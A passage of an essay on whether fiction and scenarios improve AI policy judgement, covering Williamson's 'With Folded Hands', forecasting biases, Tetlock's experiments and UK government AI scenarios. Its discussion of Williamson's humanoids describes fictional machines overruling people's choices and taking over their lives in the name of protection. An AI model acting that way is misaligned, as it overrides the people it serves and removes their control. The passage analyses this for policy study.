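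Yudkowsky's argument works against anyone who treats the events in a story as if they had happened. But he goes too far when he says that a story contains no probabilities and so is never a rational attempt at analysis. A mathematician can refute a general claim with one counterexample, and a lawyer can find a loophole in a draft contract that the client would want to know about, without either of them giving a probability.

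### Facts that authors bring with them

Stories can also contain true statements because their writers know the subject or consult people who do, as the *WarGames* screenwriters consulted Willis Ware. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie et al., 2024) discusses such cases. Readers of Hilary Mantel's Tudor novels can reasonably believe that Anne Boleyn was tried for treason, because historical novelists usually respect the main recorded events. They have much less reason to believe that she was as malign as Mantel makes her, since the records are unclear about her character and Mantel claims the right to speculate.

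Readers are not very good at separating a story's facts from its inventions. Currie and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Prentice and Gerrig in which people were more likely to accept false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious, if they believed the story containing them was fiction. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which readers said they had already known something that the researchers had made up for the story. An official could therefore pick up both true and false beliefs from a well-researched novel and not remember where they came from.

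### Stories as thought experiments

A story can teach something without relying on the author's factual knowledge if readers can check the reasoning themselves. Currie and colleagues give the example of testing a plan by imagining a case in which people follow it and it still fails, since waiting to see what goes wrong would not prevent a disaster. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) imagines such a failure in American controls on nuclear bombers, which ends in an accidental attack on the Soviet Union. However, the film's route to war depends on a mistaken account of the real procedures. If it had described them correctly, viewers would have had reason to think accidental war more likely than they had supposed.

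An imagined failure therefore counts against a plan only if the author describes the plan accurately. Williamson meets this condition because his plan is a single sentence, which he prints in full. Nothing in the words "guard men from harm" protects freedom, so a machine could carry them out perfectly while forbidding people to drive. His humanoids run on an imaginary force, "rhodomagnetism", but the gap in the wording doesn't depend on how they are powered.

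The humanoids can disobey people and still follow their directive, which requires them both to obey people and to protect them but doesn't rank these duties. When Underhill says that he wants to keep his business, a humanoid answers, "You have no choice, really". The two duties conflict here, so the machines have to put one above the other. Asimov did rank them, and he put protection first. His robots may not allow a human being to come to harm through inaction, and they must disobey any order that conflicts with this rule. Read literally, Asimov's ranking permits Williamson's result. So the story does establish that a machine can follow an instruction to the letter and still defeat its purpose.

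Other ideas in the story are only suggestions. Williamson has the humanoids take over through free trials and legal paperwork instead of force, and almost everyone accepts them at first. That seems believable, but a reader would need evidence from real markets to know whether people would sign. The story can't show how likely any of this is, because Williamson invented the answers to the questions it depends on: whether engineers would give a powerful system such a blunt instruction, whether testers would notice the flaw, and whether anyone could correct it after release.

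Philosophers disagree about whether a full story makes a better thought experiment than a bare outline. Catherine Elgin's "The Laboratory of the Mind" (2007) compares fiction to laboratory experiments, which also use artificial conditions to make one feature stand out. De Smedt and De Cruz think stories have an advantage over the short cases philosophers normally use, because short cases leave out context that affects even professionals' judgement. In one study, philosophers' judgements of cases in which one person dies to save five depended on the order in which they read the cases. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude that writers should put the missing context back and see what changes. They also cite an experiment in which people who had read fiction were more comfortable with uncertainty afterwards than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty.

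Currie takes the opposite view in his book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). According to Lamarque's review, he argues that the complexity and style of literary fiction undermine the comparison with thought experiments in science and philosophy. Thought experiments work best when they are short, address one precise problem and leave out subplots. A novel holds the reader's attention for days with surprises and vivid characters, which makes it hard to judge whether the events are plausible. In his introduction to a *Book Symposium* on the work, Currie writes that the comparison "breaks down under pressure".

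One of De Smedt and De Cruz's examples gives Currie some support. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), former convicts and their descendants live on the Moon without laws. A murder victim's friends kill the murderer, and the narrator assures us that this doesn't happen often. The colonists also started out roughly equal, so nobody has to work out who owes what for old injustices. De Smedt and De Cruz say that the novel presents in detail how an anarchist society could function, but Heinlein assumes away two of the hardest problems for such a society, controlling revenge and dealing with inherited wealth.

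The disagreement is about whether a story's details are relevant information or distractions, and the answer varies from one conclusion to another. A reader can test a conclusion by reducing the story to its premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Without Underhill's family, debts and mysterious lodger, it is still true that an order to guard people from harm doesn't protect their freedom. But our only reason to believe that Heinlein's Moon is peaceful is a detail, the narrator's assurance that killings are rare.

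### Hypotheses and second-order effects

In *Learning from Fiction?*, Boyd replies that Currie underrates imagination in science, which advances through bold ideas that often overturn accepted ones. This is a good defence of fiction as a source of ideas, but scientists go on to test their ideas and novelists usually don't. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how people arrive at a hypothesis from how they support it. Bakshi (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He uses speculative fiction to find candidate requirements for general intelligence, but keeps a requirement only if at least two independent fields of research support it.

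Policy experts can use fiction in the same way. In a response to a story by Paolo Bacigalupi, the law professor Ryan Calo said it had revealed a connection in robotics law that "had never before occurred to me". Ed Finn, who commissions such stories at Arizona State University, reports this in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, his essay in the journal Issues in Science and Technology. Calo could then check the connection against the law, so it didn't matter that the story's events were imaginary.

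Yudkowsky would reply that fiction gives people a badly skewed selection of ideas, and that these borrowed ideas stop them from having their own. This is a real problem, but officials who avoid fiction also start with preconceptions. A response to Finn in Issues in Science and Technology's *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario* points out that every policy rests on assumptions, often unstated, about the world in which it will operate. Officials can bring those assumptions into the open by reading several different stories, but if they read only one famous story, they may just replace an unstated assumption with a more exciting one.

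Finn mainly argues that storytelling forces people to think further ahead than they otherwise would. An inventor can describe a device without saying who will own it, pay for it or maintain it, or what happens if someone has an accident with it. A writer who puts characters in a world with the device has to answer such questions. Finn calls this "speculative specificity". It pushes writers to consider what a technology's direct effects will lead to, in keeping with the science fiction writers' saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam as well as the car.

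Williamson does this very well. Underhill's salesman resigns because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work. A customer wants a refund on the android she bought a week earlier. The bank refuses Underhill another loan after the humanoids' firm makes a large deposit there. Sledge expects money from his patents, but the humanoids have already put his lawyers out of business. None of this involves violence, and a one-line warning about overprotective robots would lead few readers to think about bank credit. The story could prompt a competition lawyer to ask what a regulator could do about a supplier that charges nothing and ends up owning all its customers' businesses.

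A writer who is specific has to give an answer, but it may be wrong, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Finn accepts this, and describes science fiction as exploratory rather than predictive. The writers of *Star Trek* imagined something like the mobile phone but mostly missed social media, disinformation and spam. Finn and his colleagues also studied AI in contemporary science fiction and found that the stories tended to be vague about what the systems could decide for themselves, how far their operations extended and who owned them, which are among the first things a regulator would need to know.

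Some of the benefit may go to writers more than readers. In *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, Uckelman (2024) argues that writing fiction is a way of doing philosophy, and the *AI 2027* team said they noticed new questions while writing. If so, a ministry might learn more by having its staff draft a story together than by giving them a novel.

### What a policy would be like to live under

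The humanoids' world would do extremely well in a report on a protective technology, which might list the accidents prevented, yet most readers find that world horrible. Sledge is happy after his operation, so a reader who feels that something has gone badly wrong must care about more than safety and pleasant feelings. Nozick used his experience machine to test for the same thing. An official would benefit from discovering this before choosing how to measure a policy's success.

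De Smedt and De Cruz argue that people sometimes need to be emotionally involved in a situation to appreciate its consequences. Most people who read a bare description of a runaway trolley readily agree to kill one person to save five. In an episode of the TV series *Battlestar Galactica*, leaders destroy a ship with 1,345 people aboard to save more than 47,000. They save more people per death than in the trolley case, but the decision is painful and some of them continue to feel guilty.

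It is unclear whether fiction tells readers what an experience would really be like. Lamarque reports that Currie can find no evidence about how closely the experiences people imagine while reading resemble those of people actually in such situations. Currie also suspects that fiction can make readers overconfident about understanding others, since a novelist can tell them what a character is thinking. Experiments on empathy have had mixed results. In a 2013 study, fiction made readers more empathetic over time if they had become absorbed in the story, but less empathetic if they hadn't. Currie and colleagues add that other researchers have struggled to reproduce some of the positive results, and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

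Readers may also be reacting to how the author presents a policy. Williamson gives his humanoids blind steel eyes and an unnervingly sweet voice, and he sets them against a struggling father of two. Currie and colleagues describe the general tactic of having an outlook represented by attractive characters whose charm does nothing to support it. A reader could test a reaction to Williamson by imagining warm and funny machines enforcing the same rules in a town where reckless drivers used to kill several children a year. Any objections that remain are probably to the policy itself.

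Fiction can at least get people to talk about such reactions. In *Beyond 'The Circle'*, Krishna and Ianniello (2026) based a two-hour online workshop on Dave Eggers's novel about a powerful technology company. Participants without specialist knowledge chose a theme such as surveillance, read extracts, related them to the present and imagined alternatives. Krishna and Ianniello conclude that fiction can make moral and emotional knowledge visible to people who assess technology. They call the study an exploratory proof of concept, and we can't tell from it whether an ordinary discussion of surveillance would have worked just as well.

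### Turning fiction into experiment

Researchers can replace some of an author's choices with observations. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating a technology that doesn't exist yet, randomly assigning people to different versions of it, and measuring what they think and do. Their motive is the well-known dilemma that governments can most easily steer a technology when it is new, but know least about its effects then.

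Their main example is their own research on driverless cars. Starting in 2016, they asked people what a car should do if it couldn't avoid hitting someone. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. Other teams have put participants in virtual reality, or had them take orders from a robot boss whose replies came from a hidden experimenter. Other studies found that people were less willing to cooperate with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

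These are real observations, but of present-day people in a simulation. Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways they could mislead. Participants may not behave as future users will, since people find it hard to predict their feelings even in familiar situations. The simulated technology may differ from the one that arrives. About 20 years ago, for example, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds, but the field went in another direction. Society may also change, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. More realistic simulations help mainly with the first problem. They may also make participants less likely to fill gaps in a short description with science fiction they know, which would bring fictional evidence back into the experiment.

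For these reasons, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and have moderate effects that appear quickly. They would break AI down into narrower uses, such as medical triage, instead of trying to simulate a transformed civilisation. They also warn that exact figures from such experiments could give policymakers a false sense of precision.

Nobody could test the takeover in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", but an experimenter could test one of the story's suggestions. Participants could play a game for money with an assistant that blocks risky moves. Half of them, chosen at random, could overrule it. The experimenter could then measure how many people accept the assistant, how many later pay to get rid of it, and whether being able to overrule it changes either number. The results wouldn't show how people would behave after years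 of dependence, but they could contradict the experimenter's expectations, whereas Williamson chose how his story ended.

### What fiction can improve unaided

Fiction alone can widen the range of outcomes and options people consider. Someone who had never thought that protection could go too far has a new possibility to consider once the story ends, even if nobody has verified the plot. Fiction can also help people clarify their values by making them notice that they object to something they had no word for. But they may need to read a contrasting story, or argue with someone who reacted differently, to find out whether they object to the policy or to the way the author described it.

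Fiction alone can make beliefs more accurate only where readers can check the reasoning themselves, as they can with the gap in the Prime Directive. They need other evidence to judge how probable an outcome is, how soon it might come or how real people would respond. Most policy decisions depend on those judgements, so fiction can't reliably improve decisions by itself. A minister who has read "With Folded Hands" has good reason to ask who could change a protective system's instructions after its release, but needs other evidence to decide how much money to spend on the problem.

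## Does imagining a future make it seem too likely?

A minister needs to know how likely a future like the one in "With Folded Hands" is, but reading the story may affect that judgment. People often judge how probable something is by how easily it comes to mind, a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It works fairly well in daily life, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when an event comes to mind easily for some other reason, such as a recent film.

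Tversky and Kahneman explained this in 1973 with the example of an expedition, in a passage that *Visual imagery skills and risk attitude* quotes. People judge the danger by imagining difficulties that the explorers couldn't cope with. If they vividly picture many, the expedition seems extremely dangerous, whatever the real odds. If they struggle to imagine some dangers, or don't think of them, it seems much safer than it is. So a policymaker who refuses to imagine possible futures can also misjudge their risks.

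### Imagining and believing

The classic test is Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking some students to explain the imagined event as well did not strengthen the effect. Imagining the event was apparently enough, so a scenario might sway readers even if they don't find its reasoning persuasive.

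Later researchers got similar results when people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of imagining the same event repeatedly. Thirty students in Boston listed people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random, and the students imagined a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral scene for each combination. The next day they imagined half the scenes three more times, then went through all of them once more and rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating of unpleasant scenes from 2.27 to 2.77 and of pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81, but had no clear effect on neutral ones. A committee that keeps returning to the same alarming scenario may therefore come to find it more believable without learning anything new about how likely it is.

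Szpunar and Schacter couldn't establish why this happened. Scenes that students had imagined repeatedly were easier to picture, more detailed and more arousing, and any of these changes might have made them seem more plausible. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015) again found higher plausibility ratings for repeated scenes. But the effect doesn't always appear. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (2026), Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues had some of their 187 students vividly imagine achieving each of their own goals three times, but this didn't lead the students to think success was more likely. Perhaps they already knew so much about their own prospects that a few seconds of imagining success didn't change their expectations.

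Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and their co-authors repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and only about half of the papers replicated. That is a general reason for caution about this literature, although the basic finding that imagining an event makes it seem more likely has appeared in enough different experiments to be credible. The size of the effect in a real policy discussion is unknown.

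Nobody has lived alongside superintelligence, so people can't judge its risks from direct experience. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining the Future*, propose that people faced with a new risk recall experiences that seem similar and use them to simulate it. They surveyed 4,525 Americans about COVID-19 in 2020. On average, respondents thought that 8.6 per cent of infected people would die, while scientists estimated about 0.7 per cent. People who had recently been in hospital for something else gave an average of 11.8 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for other respondents. Older people underestimated their own risk. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people could recall many misfortunes, most of them unlike COVID-19, and that these memories made death from the disease harder to imagine.

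Survey differences like these could have other causes, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they prompted people to recall particular experiences before estimating the risk of a serious cyberattack. Recalling an experience raised the estimate more if the experience seemed similar to a cyberattack. Remembering a film might have a similar effect, but the experiment used memories of people's own lives, not fiction.

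### Fear and the odds

Vivid images also change how people feel, which may separately affect their judgement. In *A causal link between mental imagery and affect-laden perception of climate change*, Karlsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2023) presented environmental threats such as floods and wildfires to 1,000 people. Some were told to picture each threat vividly, some were given no instructions, and some had to rotate shapes in their minds, which makes it hard to picture anything else. On a 100-point scale, the perceived risk of climate change rose by 4.8 points in the vivid group, 2.7 in the group without instructions and 1.4 in the shape-rotating group. The vivid group's mood changed much more, with their rating of how pleasant they felt falling by 27 points. "Risk" here could mean how bad climate change would be as well as how likely its effects are.

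A stronger claim is that frightened people stop paying attention to probability. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people waiting for an electric shock had the same heart rate whether the shock was certain or had a 50 per cent chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found that people preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when either was certain, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance of winning was low. They concluded that probability matters less to people when an outcome stirs their feelings.

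This famous result now looks doubtful. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, a large 2018 project found a small effect in the opposite direction. That project tested attractive prizes, so fear may still make people ignore the odds. But physical signs of fear, such as a pounding heart, are weak evidence of how someone would allocate a budget. An adviser can reasonably worry that a frightening scenario will raise a minister's estimate of the danger, but has less reason to assume that the minister will ignore probabilities when given them.

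### Why added detail is persuasive

A detailed story can't be more probable than any single part of it, because each part happens whenever the whole story does. People who judge the whole story more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with Linda, an invented woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly. People had apparently judged how well each statement fitted the original description, and mentioning feminism improved the fit.

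Forecasters can also judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Students made a similar mistake when they gave a probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood in North America that would drown over 1,000 people, but 3.1 per cent to a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake.

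Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A break in relations seems quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and this raises people's estimate for the whole story, although the invasion itself is unlikely. Adding a motive also raises estimates. Students thought it more likely that a smuggler under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Scenario writers routinely supply causes and motives because a story without them would be hard to follow.

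Gigerenzer (1991) objects to calling such answers fallacies, because on one respected view of probability its rules apply to how often things happen in a long series, not to a single case like Linda. Some people may also read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out such misunderstandings with a bet that didn't mention probability. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 if a chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which could win only if the shorter one also appeared. Yet 65 per cent of those playing for real money picked the longer sequence, presumably because it looked more like the rolls of a mostly green die.

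The forecasting results are harder to interpret. Nobody in Istanbul gave contradictory estimates, because each person saw only one version. The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but the mistake may be in the lower one, for the outcome without the story. Students who read only about a flood may have forgotten that an earthquake could cause one, while those who read the longer description were reminded. The detailed scenario would then have helped show that the lower estimate was too low. It would still be a mistake to give the earthquake story more than its share of the total probability of a flood.

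### Splitting an outcome into routes

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, describes this effect mathematically. It treats a judged probability as a comparison between the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each of two hypotheses. If s(A) is the support someone finds for A and s(B) the support for its rival B, then:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

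Suppose an official is judging how likely an AI system is to cause a major power cut within ten years. Considered as a single possibility, the power cut has a support of 2, while "no such power cut" has a support of 8, so the official judges the probability to be 2/10, or 20 per cent. An adviser then splits the power cut into three routes: a faulty update, an attack by criminals and a misjudged response to a storm. Each route seems less likely than the original possibility, with a support of 1.5, but together they have 4.5, so the judged probability rises to 4.5/12.5, or 36 per cent.

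This is called unpacking, and in the example it nearly doubles the probability without any new evidence about power grids. The formula doesn't show whether 20 or 36 per cent is closer to the truth. Unpacking helps if the official had overlooked the storm, but it does harm if the three routes seem more likely only because the adviser listed them separately.

The adviser has also unpacked only the power cut. Someone could do the same for the future without one, in which engineers might keep AI away from critical controls, operators might catch errors in time, or backup systems might stop an error from spreading. If this raised the support for "no such power cut" from 8 to 16, the judged probability of the power cut would fall to 4.5/20.5, or 22 per cent. Scenario writers seldom do this, because a decade without a power cut makes a dull story.

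### The arithmetic of chains

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is a good way to correct for how persuasive the story is. Suppose that a scenario needs five things to happen, and that each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent, so it will probably not come true as written even though each step is likely. With ten such steps, the probability would be about 11 per cent. For a five-step scenario to be more likely than not, its steps would need to average about 87 per cent.

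Critics can misuse this arithmetic to make almost anything look improbable. They break an outcome into many stages, give each a modest probability, and multiply them to get a tiny one. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump an even chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the stages were closely connected, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones.

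A critic can make a scenario seem much too unlikely by judging its later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and by forgetting that the same outcome could come about in another way. Five steps at 50 per cent each give a probability of 3 per cent. But suppose that the first step has a 50 per cent chance and each success makes the next more likely, so that the others have chances of 70, 80, 90 and 90 per cent. The chain then has a probability of 23 per cent, more than seven times as high. If an independent route with a 10 per cent chance could also lead to the same outcome, the total rises to 30 per cent.

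Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios also encourage overconfidence in plans. Planners can easily imagine a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, but find it harder to appreciate that a careful plan can fail in many ways, each improbable. A government might therefore be too confident in a safety programme because it has written out how the programme is supposed to work.

A story can be unlikely even when its outcome is likely. A critic of *AI 2027* can multiply the probabilities of its steps to show that events are unlikely to follow its exact course, but to show that superhuman AI is unlikely to arrive soon, the critic would have to consider all the other ways it could arrive. Enthusiasts overlook this distinction when they successfully defend the outcome and then treat every detail of the story as probable.

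### Experts who imagined Canada breaking up

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve expert forecasts as part of an almost 20-year study. His participants typically had doctorates and an average of 12 years' experience in their fields. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better.

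Scenario consultants advise clients to imagine a wide range of futures as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock had some of his experts try this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. When the experts were first asked simply whether the country would break up, their probabilities added up to 1. They then gave probabilities for more specific futures that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot correctly add up to more than 1.

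The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate. Econlib, an economics website, reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that accuracy fell most among foxes who specialised in the country in question. Tetlock thought that as people explored specific contingencies, with vivid images and plausible plots, it became "increasingly taxing" to keep the other possibilities in mind. Specialist knowledge probably added to the problem, because an expert on Quebec knows enough about its parties and provincial finances to make almost any route to secession convincing, and a fox is willing to take each route seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger possibilities, which helped their accuracy in this case.

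Consultants sometimes end such an exercise by asking people to adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100 per cent. Collins reports that this didn't return the foxes to their original probabilities, and that their adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Support theory suggests that adjusting the total can't correct for having imagined one outcome in more detail than another. In the power cut example, the official's probabilities add up to 100 per cent both before and after the adviser divides the power cut into routes, but the power cut has a bigger share afterwards.

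The impossible totals are clear evidence of muddled thinking, whatever happened later. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because it comes from only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point in 1995, and if they had approved it, the open-minded specialists might have looked wise. The exercise does show that considering a wider range of ideas can make people's estimates worse, even when those people are experts.

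### A fairer test of scenario training

Tetlock later helped to run a much larger experiment in which scenario methods did better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran while competing in a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Over two years, volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a 45-minute course (approximately) in scenarios, a course of similar length in probability, or no training.

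The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens, and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

Scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both, though probability training's lead over scenario training may not be firm. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, looked again at first-year volunteers who had worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. Their average score (lower is better) was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either kind, an improvement of about 10 per cent. Whether probability training is the better kind therefore depends partly on which forecasters are counted, but scenario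 training beat no training in both analyses.

The scenario course was very different from reading a vivid story or spending a session on the collapse of Canada, which may explain why its result seems to contradict Tetlock's earlier one. It taught people to generate new futures and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change, constructing incoherent scenarios, and making the mistake of the experts on Canada, who gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 1. Volunteers also learned to set out the best and worst cases and to give a range that they were 95 per cent sure would contain the answer.

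The experiment therefore supports teaching people to use scenarios carefully, but it can't show whether imagining more futures helped or whether the warnings accounted for the whole benefit. Researchers could test this by randomly giving forecasters a vivid story, the same story with the warnings, the warnings alone, or neither. The questions stayed open for only about three months on average, and forecasters could see their scores. Someone imagining society in 2040 won't get that feedback and has far more room to invent.

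One question in the tournament shows the opposite danger, that an event can seem too unlikely because few people imagine how it could happen. In September 2011 the researchers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about as badly as if they had stuck to 15 per cent throughout, and worse than untrained people working alone. Events with a 15 per cent chance happen fairly often, so this wasn't necessarily a poor forecast. But hardly anyone would have written that particular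 scenario, and a forecaster who counted only the scenarios that came to mind would have given an even lower estimate.

### Protecting a judgement from a good story

The simplest protection is to write down a probability before reading the scenario, because otherwise the reader will probably not notice that their estimate has changed. If it rises afterwards, the reader can check whether a fact or argument justifies the change, such as a route to the outcome they had overlooked, or whether they are only reacting to a memorable scene.

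That first estimate should start from how often the event happened in a comparison class, meaning a group of similar past cases. Chang and colleagues apply this to the American belief in 2003 that Iraq had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Only about 17 per cent of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons. Iraq's own record justified a higher estimate, but analysts should have questioned the gap between 17 per cent and near certainty, and there is no record that they did. In the fourth year of the tournament, forecasters who said they had used comparison classes were more accurate than those who cited other principles they had learned. However, the forecasters chose which principles to use, and questions with obvious precedents may have been easier. Advanced AI has no obvious precedent, so an adviser would do better to try several comparisons, such as electricity and nuclear weapons,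 and see how much the answers differ.

Anyone who imagines specific routes to an outcome should spend as much effort on routes to its alternatives, including the boring ones. The probabilities of all the mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 100 per cent. If they add up to 158, it is better to ask which estimates have risen and why than to scale them all down, which hides the problem. It also helps to compare the detailed story with the outcome alone and ask how the story could be more likely. In the die experiment, 76 per cent of a new group accepted the correct argument when someone explained it to them.

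The wording of the question also matters. Chang and colleagues cite work by Gigerenzer and others showing that people reason more consistently about frequencies than about single probabilities. An adviser could therefore ask a minister to picture 100 countries introducing the same AI system and estimate in how many it would cause a major power cut within ten years.

A department could also ask people who didn't write a scenario to estimate its probability. They are less likely to have grown attached to it, and averaging several independent estimates, a method recommended in the probability training, should reduce the effect of any one person's enthusiasm. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement, but it would be easy to try. Officials who only want to know whether a plan would work in a particular future don't need to estimate that future's probability, as long as nobody later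 quotes the scenario as a forecast.

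## Can scenarios help choose a policy when nobody knows the odds?

A government can't put off every decision about AI until forecasters agree on how fast the technology will advance. A hospital that signs a ten-year software contract is already making an assumption about that speed. Officials can use exploratory scenarios to choose a policy without settling the odds. They describe several contrasting futures and look for policies that do tolerably well in all of them. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced AI scenarios for this purpose in 2023 and 2026, so we can see how the method works and how well its results have lasted.

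### From 32 futures to five

GO-Science prepared the first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team began with 27 factors that were both important and hard to predict, then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable the most advanced AI would be, who would control it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. The team then described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

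The team compared every extreme with every other and threw out combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts thought, for instance, that people and businesses were unlikely to trust AI that had safety problems, so heavy use fitted better with safe systems. This left 13 combinations, and a vote among experts helped pick the final five. Writers then gave each a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and turned it into a story.

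A workshop could hardly cover 13 futures in a day, so someone has to narrow them down. But the final cut removed eight combinations that had passed the coherence test, so a policy that fails only in one of those eight would look safe.

GO-Science also left new British government action out of its scenarios, so that officials could add their own policies to each story and think through the results. It left out largely favourable futures too, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Leaving out those futures helps officials find problems, but it biases a stress test against doing nothing, which is unlikely to do well in futures selected for their difficulties.

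### What had to change by 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, using the same method but rewriting every story. There are now six uncertainties, because the office separated job losses from adoption after reviewers pointed out that people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks by 2030. If progress continues, it matches most people at most mental tasks by then, and if progress takes off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office declined to estimate how likely any scenario is.

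| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI is far more capable; adoption score cut from 2 to 1, the lowest plausible level for 2030 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability score cut from 3 to 1, to represent a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption score raised from 3 to 5, since mass job losses need mass use |
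| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety score cut from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Merged with the scenario above |
| None | Augmented Growth | New and more hopeful, to balance risks and opportunities |

The most telling revision is to the slowest scenario, which had seemed plausible in 2023 but was out of date less than three years later. In "AI Disappoints", the AI of 2030 struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision. In "Slow Burn", which replaced it, AI writes nearly all computer code and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. The office cites measurements by METR, a group that tests advanced AI. In March 2024, the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. By February 2026, they succeeded as often on tasks that take 12 hours.

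The new lower limit may not last long either. On the slowest path, the AI of 2030 can complete programming and similar tasks that would take an experienced person days. In February 2026, AI could already succeed half the time at 12-hour tasks, which are longer than a working day, and the office mentions early signs that tasks lasting weeks could follow. "Slow Burn" could still be right about weak adoption and modest economic growth, since these depend on law, trust and organisations' habits. But officials who treat it as the slowest plausible case for capability should check it against new measurements every few months.

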